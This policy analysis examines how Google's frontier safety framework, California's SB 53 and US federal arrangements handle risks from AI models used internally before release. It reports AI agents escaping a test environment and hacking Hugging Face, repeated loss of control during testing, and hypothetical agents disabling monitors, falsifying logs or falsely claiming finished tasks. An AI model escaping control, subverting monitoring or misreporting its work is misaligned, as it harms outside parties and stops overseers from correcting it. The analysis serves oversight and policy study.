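The argument that measurement is still immature is harder to answer. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. Under a rigid duty to report, governments might receive many alarms about models that turned out to be harmless, as Deep Think apparently would have been, and learn to ignore them. Worse, the duty would give Google a reason to avoid finding that a model had reached a CCL. Since Google chooses the tests and interprets the results, it might test less or demand stronger proof.

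Google could mark its notice to a government as provisional, which is essentially what OpenAI did in its announcement about Astra. Ambiguous evidence is also a reason to involve others, because that is when a second group of experts helps most. Google's incentive to avoid finding dangerous capabilities is a real problem, but it exists even without a duty to report. One remedy would be to require notice at a point that is harder to dispute, such as the start of large-scale internal use, regardless of test results. The drawback is that governments would receive more notices about harmless models.

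One argument against leaving the decision to Google's discretion is that Google has a conflict of interest. To use the clause, it has to conclude that one of its own models poses a serious danger to the public that it hasn't dealt with, and then tell a body that might delay the model. People in that position will tend to look for another safeguard, or another interpretation of the evidence, before they report the danger. The GovAI analysis makes the more general criticism that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

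Google sometimes has good reasons to talk to governments. Governments know more than Google about weapons and foreign spies, and Google would look terrible if it had hidden a danger that later caused a disaster. NDTV's *Google Restricts Access To New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Google said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon. But these reasons are strongest when Google wants help and weakest when it expects a government to object. Google may well expect objections to a model that is speeding up its research and that it very much wants to keep using.

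Outsiders also can't check whether Google follows the clause. If Google never tells a government anything, the public can't tell whether no model has met the conditions or Google has ignored them. Notices about dangerous unreleased models often do have to be secret while a model is still vulnerable to theft, but this doesn't justify permanent silence. Google could publish a yearly count of the times it used the clause, which would reveal very little even if the count were one.

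## What California requires developers to say about internal use

Google can choose whether to use its clause on telling governments, but it must follow California law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to explain how they handle the risks of internal use and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

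The Legislature left most of the detail to the developers. Its previous attempt at such a law, SB 1047, would have required them to assess their models for critical harms before release and to hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 2025 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), called the new bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

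### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers.

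Google easily meets the revenue test, since it and its affiliates take in more than $500 million on an average day. The computing test is harder for outsiders to check. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, but that other major laboratories would probably cross it soon. Brookings listed Google DeepMind among the five to eight companies that the law covers. A developer meets the computing test once it starts training one model above the threshold, and Google has trained at least one new flagship model since the Carnegie estimate, so the law very probably applies to it.

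An unreleased model can count as a frontier model. But a model below the computing threshold falls outside the law however dangerous it is, and the Carnegie Endowment warned that better algorithms could produce riskier models with less computing power. This could matter inside Google, where researchers might prefer a small, cheap model for running thousands of experiments. Developers often train such models to imitate larger ones, and the Legislature didn't specify whether the larger model's training counts towards the smaller one's computing total.

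### Catastrophic risk

The duties on internal use concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Because the definition includes storage and use, a model can pose a catastrophic risk even if Google never releases it.

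The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

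The Legislature excluded some risks, including those from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model and those from the federal government's lawful activity. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

Google's CBRN critical level fits this definition fairly well, but its cyber level doesn't. A model can reach Google's cyber level by giving human attackers a lot of help, whereas the law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight. The Legislature seems to have narrowed the definition on purpose. The committee's earlier analysis for a July hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), described a version of the bill that covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". If Google found that an internal model could make human hackers far more destructive, it could argue that this was not a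 catastrophic risk under the law.

The definition also excludes most harmful manipulation, except unsupervised fraud or extortion. It excludes faster AI research too, because having less time to prepare for more powerful AI is not a single incident that kills people or destroys property. That risk would count only if Google could foresee faster research causing a particular disaster, such as a model escaping its control.

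The law covers misalignment better. It includes the risk of a model evading its developer's control, which is close to what Google tries to detect with its stealth and situational awareness level. California's rules on internal use can apply if an assessment of a model at that level considers whether the model could escape control and cause a disaster. Google's clause on telling governments doesn't cover that level.

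### Deployment and internal use

Internal use doesn't count as deployment under SB 53, however many employees are involved. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available "to a third party for use, modification, copying ...", and Google's own employees aren't a third party in the ordinary sense. The Legislature also wrote of a decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", which would be an odd phrase if internal use were a kind of deployment.

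Giving a model to outsiders also doesn't count as deployment in California if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google's framework treats access for a few trusted testers as an external deployment, so a model could be deployed under Google's definition but not under California's. It is less clear whether sharing a model with a sister company, such as the self-driving car business Waymo, counts as deployment, because the Legislature uses the term "affiliate" only to calculate revenue.

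This definition determines when the public gets a report. A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and release date, and summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The developer can include all this in a model card. If Google used a model internally for a year and then retired it, Google would not have to publish a transparency report on that model.

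If Google did release the model, the transparency report probably wouldn't have to cover risks from the earlier internal use. The law could be read to require this, because it calls for summaries of assessments of "catastrophic risks from the frontier model" made under the developer's framework, and doesn't limit these to risks that begin at release. But according to the Assembly committee, the September bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, and a court would probably hesitate to use the transparency report to require their disclosure again.

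### What a developer must publish in advance

SB 53 also requires each large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which applies to its frontier models whether or not it has deployed them. The developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects. The ones that bear most directly on internal use are:

- reviewing its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to use a model extensively internally
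- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"
- protecting unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.

Developers must describe their approach but don't have to meet a standard. The Assembly committee wrote that developers would have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer with a poor approach could probably satisfy this part of the law by describing that approach accurately. The Legislature also didn't define "extensively", which might refer to the number of employees, the amount of computing power or the importance of the work. Ten researchers who run a hundred thousand copies of a model are using it extensively if the measure is computing power, but not if it is the number of employees.

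The more demanding requirement is that the developer "implement" and "comply with" what it publishes, so a voluntary promise can become a legal obligation. When Google writes that it "will carry out" periodic assessments of models at the stealth level, it has to do so. Google must also comply with its clause on telling governments, but this adds little because it only "aims" to share information.

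This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to do assessments "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to do one every 30 days. But anyone can read and criticise the framework, and an embarrassing lack of detail might lead legislators to demand more. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so Google can't secretly weaken a commitment about internal use.

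### Summaries for the state

The law's most direct rule on unreleased models requires a large frontier developer to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The summaries are confidential and are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing.

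Unlike Google's clause, this rule specifies a recipient and a default timetable. It also applies without a finding that the risk is unmitigated, so Google would still have to send California a summary if it assessed an internal model and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

The Legislature didn't specify what a summary must contain. A summary might name the model, its capability level, how many employees use it and what permissions they have given it, or it might be a paragraph about Google's models in general. For the public transparency report, by contrast, the Legislature separately requires the results of assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk should stop a developer from leaving out an alarming result, but it probably wouldn't prevent a brief summary.

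The timetable suits routine supervision better than urgent warnings. If Google assessed a model just after sending its quarterly summaries, Cal OES might not hear about it for almost three months. The alternative schedule could make the delay longer, since the law doesn't set a maximum or require Cal OES to approve the developer's choice. The schedule must be "reasonable", but that might still allow a gap of six months or a year.

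The July version of the bill was much stronger. As the Assembly committee described it then, a developer would have had to publish on its website "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, with redactions to protect, for example, trade secrets and national security. It would also have had to state its reporting schedule, "specified in days", in its public safety protocol. By September, the bill required only a summary of the assessment, sent to one state office instead of published, and developers no longer had to make the schedule public.

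### Must there be an assessment?

The words "any assessment" leave it unclear whether Google must assess the risks of internal use or only summarise the assessments it happens to make. On the second reading, a developer could avoid reporting by not assessing the risks.

The wording favours the weaker reading, because a requirement to summarise any assessment doesn't obviously require a developer to make one. The Legislature also didn't say when an assessment of internal use must take place or what it should test. It could have done so, since SB 1047 would have expressly required developers to assess, before deploying a model, whether it could cause critical harm. The Assembly committee's phrase "whether and how" also suggests that a developer might truthfully answer that it doesn't assess internal use.

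There are decent arguments on the other side. Summaries every three months make little sense if companies need not have anything to summarise. The committee thought the summaries were particularly important because "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". The Legislature also directed that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". Developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, which seems to assume that they do assess it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* goes further, reading this as a requirement that the framework "assess catastrophic risk from internal use".

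But describing an approach to assessment is different from assessing every model. SB 53 probably creates no separate duty to assess internal use, but makes a developer carry out whatever assessments its framework promises. If Google's framework says it will assess a certain kind of internal model, Google must do so and then send California a summary. If the framework leaves the assessment to Google's discretion, California law probably doesn't require it.

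Once an assessment exists, however, the word "any" makes the rule on internal use broader than the rule on public transparency reports, which cover only assessments made under the developer's framework. A risk analysis by Google's security team could count even if nobody at Google considered it part of the Frontier Safety Framework.

An assessment that finds no material risk should count as well. The Legislature elsewhere describes the same summaries as covering "the potential for catastrophic risk", which would include assessments that found no such risk. That wording counts against the objection that a "catastrophic risk" is by definition material, so an assessment that finds no material risk isn't an assessment of catastrophic risk. This matters because companies will presumably reach reassuring conclusions most of the time, and a regulator that saw only the alarming ones would have nothing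 to compare them with.

It is harder to say which tests concern internal use. If Google is deciding whether to release a model and tests whether it can help a novice make a pathogen, the test measures a risk from customers. The result also bears on what an employee could do with the model, but Google could reasonably say it had not assessed that risk. Google could therefore send Cal OES nothing about a biological capability it had measured thoroughly.

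Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the office's page on reporting, doesn't resolve these questions. It quotes the statute and invites developers to submit "periodic summaries of any assessments", but doesn't specify whether a developer with no assessments should submit a statement saying so. Such a statement would be useful because the office otherwise can't tell whether a company has assessed nothing or forgotten to report.

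### Critical safety incidents

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly committee understood this as an additional requirement, so the developer would still have to report to Cal OES within the 15 days.

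An incident report gives the date of the incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use. The state could therefore learn that Google was using a model internally before the public knew about it.

But a model can reach all of Google's critical levels without causing an incident, because the duty depends on what has happened, not on what a model can do. Most of the definition also requires someone to get hurt. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury.

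The treatment of theft is particularly weak. If spies stole the weights of an unreleased model that had reached Google's cyber level, Google wouldn't have to report the theft under this rule until the thieves had used the model to injure someone or cause a catastrophe. By then, a government could do far less about the stolen copy than if it had been warned on the first day. The July version required a report of unauthorised access to the weights even if no harm followed. The committee later listed the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

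Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the only kind of reportable incident that doesn't require harm. A coding agent at Google that switched off the software monitoring it and then falsified its logs might qualify. An agent that falsely claimed to have finished a task probably wouldn't, because the lie wouldn't weaken Google's controls.

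The rule excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible, because a good safety test tries to provoke bad behaviour, and developers might run fewer such tests if they had to report every success to the state. But the best evidence about an internal model may then never count as an incident. If a model deceived Google's researchers in such a test, Google would have no incident to report, but it might have 15 days to report the same deception if it happened while the model was fixing code.

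Google would also have to notice the deception, since the deadline runs from discovery. It would then have to decide whether the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, a condition that was not in the bill in July. Many of the strange things agents do in ordinary work will be hard to classify, and a company can easily conclude that an odd episode was a malfunction.

### Google's framework under the law

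Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic introduced a separate framework for complying with it. Google appears to have no such document, so its Frontier Safety Framework presumably serves as its framework under the law.

Google doesn't state the document's legal status in version 3.1, which never mentions California or Cal OES. SB 53 appears only in the web address of Anthropic's compliance framework, which Google cites in a footnote. There are some signs that Google had regulation in mind. For example, Google DeepMind defines frontier models as capable of "a wide range of distinctive tasks", a phrase that also appears in SB 53's definition of a foundation model. This is only slight evidence, and Google could easily add a sentence confirming the document's legal status.

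The table compares version 3.1 with the subjects that matter most for internal use.

| What SB 53 asks the developer to describe | What Google's version 3.1 contains | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Five critical levels and two tracked levels | Specific, but not linked to the law's figures for casualties or damage |
| Review of safeguards before extensive internal use | A review before high-risk internal deployment of models at the stealth or ML R&D levels | Specific for those levels, absent for CBRN, cyber and manipulation |
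| Assessing and managing risk from internal use | Periodic assessments at the stealth level, and a statement that baseline controls deal with insider misuse | Specific for misalignment, general for misuse |
| The risk of a model circumventing oversight | A capability level for models that can get round basic oversight, with monitoring of written reasoning as a possible safeguard | Specific about the ability, general about when Google will test for it |
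| Security of unreleased weights | Recommended security levels, with examples such as insider risk teams | Specific, but Google may accept other security that it judges adequate |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | A mention of detecting, responding to and reporting incidents as part of "post-market monitoring" | General for released models, absent for unreleased ones |
| Internal governance | Legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures | General |

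Google's approach works best for misalignment, where the law and the framework complement each other. If Google finds a model at the stealth level, it must assess the model because it promised to in its framework, and the law requires it to send California a summary of any assessment that deals with catastrophic risk. But Google still has set no deadline for finding out whether an internal model has reached that level.

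California's law refers to how much a developer uses a model internally, while Google's review depends on what employees use it for. If all of Google's engineers used a new model to write ordinary product code, the use would surely be extensive but might not be high-risk by Google's definition. Google might reply that its approach is to require no special review of such use unless the purpose is dangerous. That may well be enough for California, but readers have to infer that approach.

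Google bases its view that ordinary controls are sufficient against misuse by employees on "our current assessment of these risk domains". This closely resembles an assessment of risk from internal use, and SB 53 requires a summary of any such assessment that concerns catastrophic risk. At least the CBRN part must come close to meeting that condition, since a scientist at Google who used a model to make a weapon could cause a disaster of the kind the law describes. So Google has probably owed Cal OES at least one summary since it reached this view, even if no model has reached a critical level. Google could respond that this was a general judgement about its controls and not an assessment of its frontier models. That would be more convincing if the law referred to assessments of particular models, but it refers to internal use of the developer's "frontier models" in general.

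Google's language also makes it hard to match its findings to the law. Its levels concern "severe" harm, which it doesn't quantify, while California's definition of catastrophic risk gives figures for casualties and damage. A model could reach a CCL, such as the cyber one, without posing a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. It could also pose one while below every CCL if it was good at evading control. The framework doesn't translate between the two, though Google may have an internal document that does.

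The biggest gap concerns incidents. "Post-market monitoring" normally means watching a product after customers have it, so a reader of the framework can't tell how Google would identify an incident involving a model that only employees use, who would investigate it, or who would decide whether to report it. Google presumably has procedures for this, as large companies do for security incidents, but SB 53 requires a published description, and the framework contains only one passing reference.

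Even so, it would be hard to argue that Google's framework plainly violates the law. The law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and Google writes at least something relevant to nearly all of them. A stricter reader could argue that Google mentions some subjects, especially incidents, without describing its approach to them. The dispute would depend on how much detail the word "describes" requires, which the Legislature didn't specify.

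The change from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Google's framework raises a similar question. Version 3.0 was a week old when Newsom signed SB 53, and was still the latest version when the law took effect. Version 3.1 merged misalignment with ML R&D, which looks like a material modification, and the law requires developers to publish a justification for such changes. Google's list of changes explains the stronger security levels as protection against insiders and outside groups, but gives no reason for the merger. GovAI's analysis said Google merged the two "presumably because the two risks have similar threat models", and noted that 3.1 was the only version Google had released without a press release.

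### Google's reporting schedule

Google doesn't appear to have disclosed when it sends summaries to Cal OES. Its framework and Google DeepMind's frontier safety page give no schedule, and Cal OES's reporting page doesn't list one for any developer. SB 53 doesn't require Google or Cal OES to publish the schedule.

Unless Google has told the office otherwise, the default of every three months applies. About three rounds of summaries would then have been due between January and early December 2026, provided that Google had assessments to summarise. If Google has chosen another schedule, the public doesn't know how often it must report. Google could safely publish the interval, because nobody could learn from it what any model can do.

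## What California does with the reports it receives

Google's summaries of internal-use risks go into a confidential state system, and SB 53 gives the public no right to see them. The state can sue a developer that fails to send its summaries or sends misleading ones, but it has few ways to detect either violation.

### Inside Cal OES

Developers submit their summaries through a secure online portal, which the public can also use to report critical safety incidents. Cal OES presents the portal under the name of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state government's cybersecurity work. The first official to read about an unreleased Google model may therefore be a specialist in cybersecurity rather than AI.

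SB 53 requires the state to handle internal-use summaries and incident reports quite differently, according to the section reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack.

| | Internal-use summary | Critical safety incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits it | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers or members of the public |
| Must Cal OES review it? | The law doesn't say | Yes, if it comes from a developer |
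| Who in the state may read it | Only "personnel with a specific need to know" | No specific limit |
| Who else may receive it | The law doesn't say | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |
| Can the public request it? | No | No |
| Does it feed into an annual report? | No | Yes, from 2027 |

Strangely, Cal OES must review incident reports but has no stated duty to review the summaries. It could file a summary unread without breaking any rule in this section of the law, though it presumably reads them, since there would be little point in collecting them otherwise. It also doesn't have to reply to the developer or tell anyone what it found.

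The secrecy is easier to defend because a frank summary might reveal an unreleased product or a weakness in Google's monitoring. Google would also probably write less if competitors could read it. But secrecy prevents outside experts from pointing out that a summary is poor.

### Passing a summary on

Cal OES might want to share an internal-use summary that described a seriously dangerous model. The law lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but it has no such provision for internal-use summaries. A court could easily infer that the Legislature didn't intend the summaries to be shared, especially as the law restricts access to them.

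That reading would make the ban on misleading statements almost useless here, because developers send the summaries to Cal OES, which couldn't show a suspicious one to the Attorney General, the official who can sue over it. It seems more likely that a state lawyer investigating a developer would count as someone with a need to know. The phrase is harder to apply to a federal agency, so Cal OES might be free to tell the federal government about a minor incident but not about a model that Google had judged extremely dangerous.

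When the state passes on an incident or employee report, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This leaves the decision to officials, and the developer cannot veto it.

### What the public will get

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor. The report will give anonymized, aggregated information only about critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This section of the law doesn't expressly require publication, although reports to the Legislature normally become public.

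Incident reports state whether the incident was associated with internal use, so Cal OES could publish a separate total for such incidents, though it doesn't have to. Few companies are large enough to train frontier models, so a category with one or two incidents might reveal which company was involved. The office may therefore prefer to publish one combined figure for all incidents.

The annual report could also become less complete. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's incident rule, even if the federal rule doesn't require developers to report anything to California. A developer that chose this option could report its incidents only to the federal government. It would still have to send California its internal-use summaries, because a different section of the law requires them.

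Two other annual documents begin on the same date. According to the law firm Goodwin's guide to SB 53 (2025), the Attorney General will report on disclosures by employees, again in anonymized and aggregated form, and the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions. Neither document has to draw on the internal-use summaries, so the law doesn't require the state to publish anything based on them, even a count of how many it received.

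A public records request might still reveal whether Google has replaced the default of reporting every three months. The exemption from such requests covers the summaries, incident reports and employee reports, and a letter in which Google told Cal OES how often it would report isn't obviously any of these. Cal OES might find another ground for refusing to release the letter, but a request would take little effort.

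### Penalties, false statements and records

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a developer, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Cal OES can't fine developers itself. Violations include failing to send a required document, failing to report an incident, not following the developer's own framework and making a prohibited false statement.

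These penalties are small for Google. If each missing summary counts as one violation, the penalties for sending none for a year would total at most $4 million on the default timetable. Google would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so it should apply to a confidential summary. But it exempts statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects developers who make honest mistakes in an immature science, but the Attorney General would have to argue about what Google's researchers reasonably believed at the time.

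SB 53 also lets a developer redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Goodwin reads the permission as covering the summaries too. The law's wording suggests otherwise, since it refers to documents that a developer publishes. The dispute may not matter much, because a developer that writes its own summary can leave a subject out instead of redacting it.

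The gap in record keeping is more serious. The five-year rule applies to redacted information, and the law doesn't seem to require a developer to keep the full assessment behind a summary. An investigator who became suspicious two years later would depend on whatever records Google had kept.

### Enforcement so far

California doesn't appear to have brought a case over an internal-use summary. An early accusation under SB 53 concerned a released product, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group said in February that OpenAI had broken the law with the model, and that OpenAI denied it.

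The most important case so far concerns unreleased models. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it.

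Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. That is probably because most kinds of critical safety incident under the law require someone to get hurt. If Cal OES keeps to that view, its first annual report won't have to count one of the best-known AI incidents of the year.

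Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) said that the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit also treats OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance. The complaint's title page cites those two laws and not SB 53.

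Bonta wants OpenAI to pay civil penalties, change its practices and give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that its response to the hack has been extensive and transparent (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press).

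In the complaint, Bonta also says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may disagree, and no court has ruled on it. But if Bonta is right, California struggled to find out what had happened inside the company even though it already knew about a serious incident and had legal power to demand documents.

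None of these actions involves Google. Bonta's investigation of OpenAI followed a hack that was already public. If a Google model had reached a critical level without attacking anyone outside the company, his office would have had no similar reason to investigate.

### How the state might notice a poor summary

Cal OES knows each developer's schedule, but a missing summary doesn't prove a violation, because the developer may not have made an assessment. A summary with little detail is even harder to challenge, since the office would have only Google's own account of its work.

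The state's best way to check a summary may be to compare it with what Google publishes later. If a future report described stealth tests on an internal version in March, Cal OES could check whether the summary for that quarter mentioned them. An omission would give Cal OES reason to question Google, but it wouldn't prove the summary was incomplete, because Google might say those tests concerned risks from release. This method doesn't work for a model that Google never releases.

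Cal OES could also compare companies' reports. If two developers sent twenty pages each quarter and a third sent two paragraphs, the office would know which one to ask for more detail. But the section on reporting doesn't give it power to demand the full assessment, interview employees or test the model, so the third developer could decline.

The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to media reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism seems right for internal use of models, where journalists have less evidence than they do with a product anyone can try.

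The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) cited an estimate that the state Department of Justice would need eight people and about $2 million a year to review incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. The department said it would need new funding to cover this. The estimate seems to date from a version of the bill that sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The analysis gives no figure for Cal OES, which now receives the reports.

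### The Carnegie Endowment's study

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how California should carry out SB 53. The study describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what the companies say. It presents this as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules.

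California relies much more on trusting developers' internal-use summaries than on checking them. The study partly acknowledges this, concluding that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to judge a developer's claims. The law is also less useful as a source of evidence for policymakers when only a few officials see the evidence about unreleased models. Cal OES could reduce this problem by publishing general lessons from the summaries without naming companies, but the law does not call for this.

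Singer and colleagues also say that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They list triage, or deciding which reports need attention first, among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every incident report from a developer but sets no order of priority. If even a quarter of the episodes that Bonta attributes to OpenAI were reportable, OpenAI alone would have sent about 20 reports, and the public can submit an unlimited number.

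The study also says California will need to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may cause a very rapid increase in capabilities. This concern bears directly on Google's ML R&D levels, because a model could reach them entirely through internal use and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mostly leaves out faster research. Google may not have to mention the subject in the summaries, so even checking them perfectly wouldn't fix the problem.

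One of the authors, Michael Chen, did the work at the University of Oxford and has since joined Cal OES. His appointment is an encouraging sign that the office is hiring people who know the law well, but it is little evidence of how many staff read the summaries. Another author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic, which must report under the same law.

### Proposals for stronger reporting

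The Hugging Face hack led some to change their positions. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

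On 7 December Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that deals more directly with internal use. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), developers would have to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power goes to safety and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the computing power a company could devote to recursive self-improvement, and Cal OES would review the cap every quarter.

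A published, verified monthly report would fix many of the problems with a confidential summary that a developer writes and schedules itself. It might still not reveal which capability levels a model had reached, because computing power is a different measure from capability. The bill would also make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others, which SB 53 doesn't require. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but didn't name them, though Google would very likely be one.

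## Other ways governments hear about unreleased models

Several governments besides California's have arrangements for learning about AI models before the public does. Most take effect when a company plans to release a model, so they are better at giving officials a few weeks' notice of a dangerous product than at alerting them to a dangerous model that Google does not plan to release.

### Testing by the US government

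The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. It cannot require developers to share their models, so it makes voluntary agreements with them. A security specialist quoted by CPO Magazine said that Google, Microsoft and xAI had such agreements before June 2026.

JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* reported in May that developers would regularly give CAISI pre-release versions of their models to test for risks, including those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous capabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also lists chemical weapons and says the testing began under President Biden.

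These subjects overlap with most of Google's capability levels. CAISI also gets the model itself, whereas Google's clause on telling governments mentions only information about it. CAISI could therefore conclude that a model was dangerous even if Google disagreed.

A "pre-release version" normally means a version of a model the company intends to release. Google doesn't appear to have published its agreement with CAISI, so it is unclear whether the agreement covers models meant only for employees, or how early CAISI sees those meant for release. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that Google and others submit their latest models for federal review. That could mean the latest models Google has trained or, more likely, the latest ones it is about to sell.

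### The White House framework

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump added another arrangement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers can:

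- ask whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners.

Google could use this process to tell the NSA about a model that only employees have. But it doesn't have to ask, and the answer has no consequences under the order if Google doesn't plan to release the model. The period of government access is counted back from a planned release, so it never begins for an internal model. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that offered access two days before release would still comply with the order.

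The order bases the designation on hacking ability, so it leaves out most of Google's capability levels. A model could help a novice make a pathogen, or replace a team of AI researchers, without being covered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. This sounds broader, but Axios' sources said neither term was clearly defined.

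Google knows more about these rules than the public does. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, lists Google among the companies that know the details. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

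Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework's benchmarks and thresholds are both classified. Secrecy makes sense for the tests, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It is harder to see why the public can't know whether the framework covers internal use, or how many models the government has reviewed.

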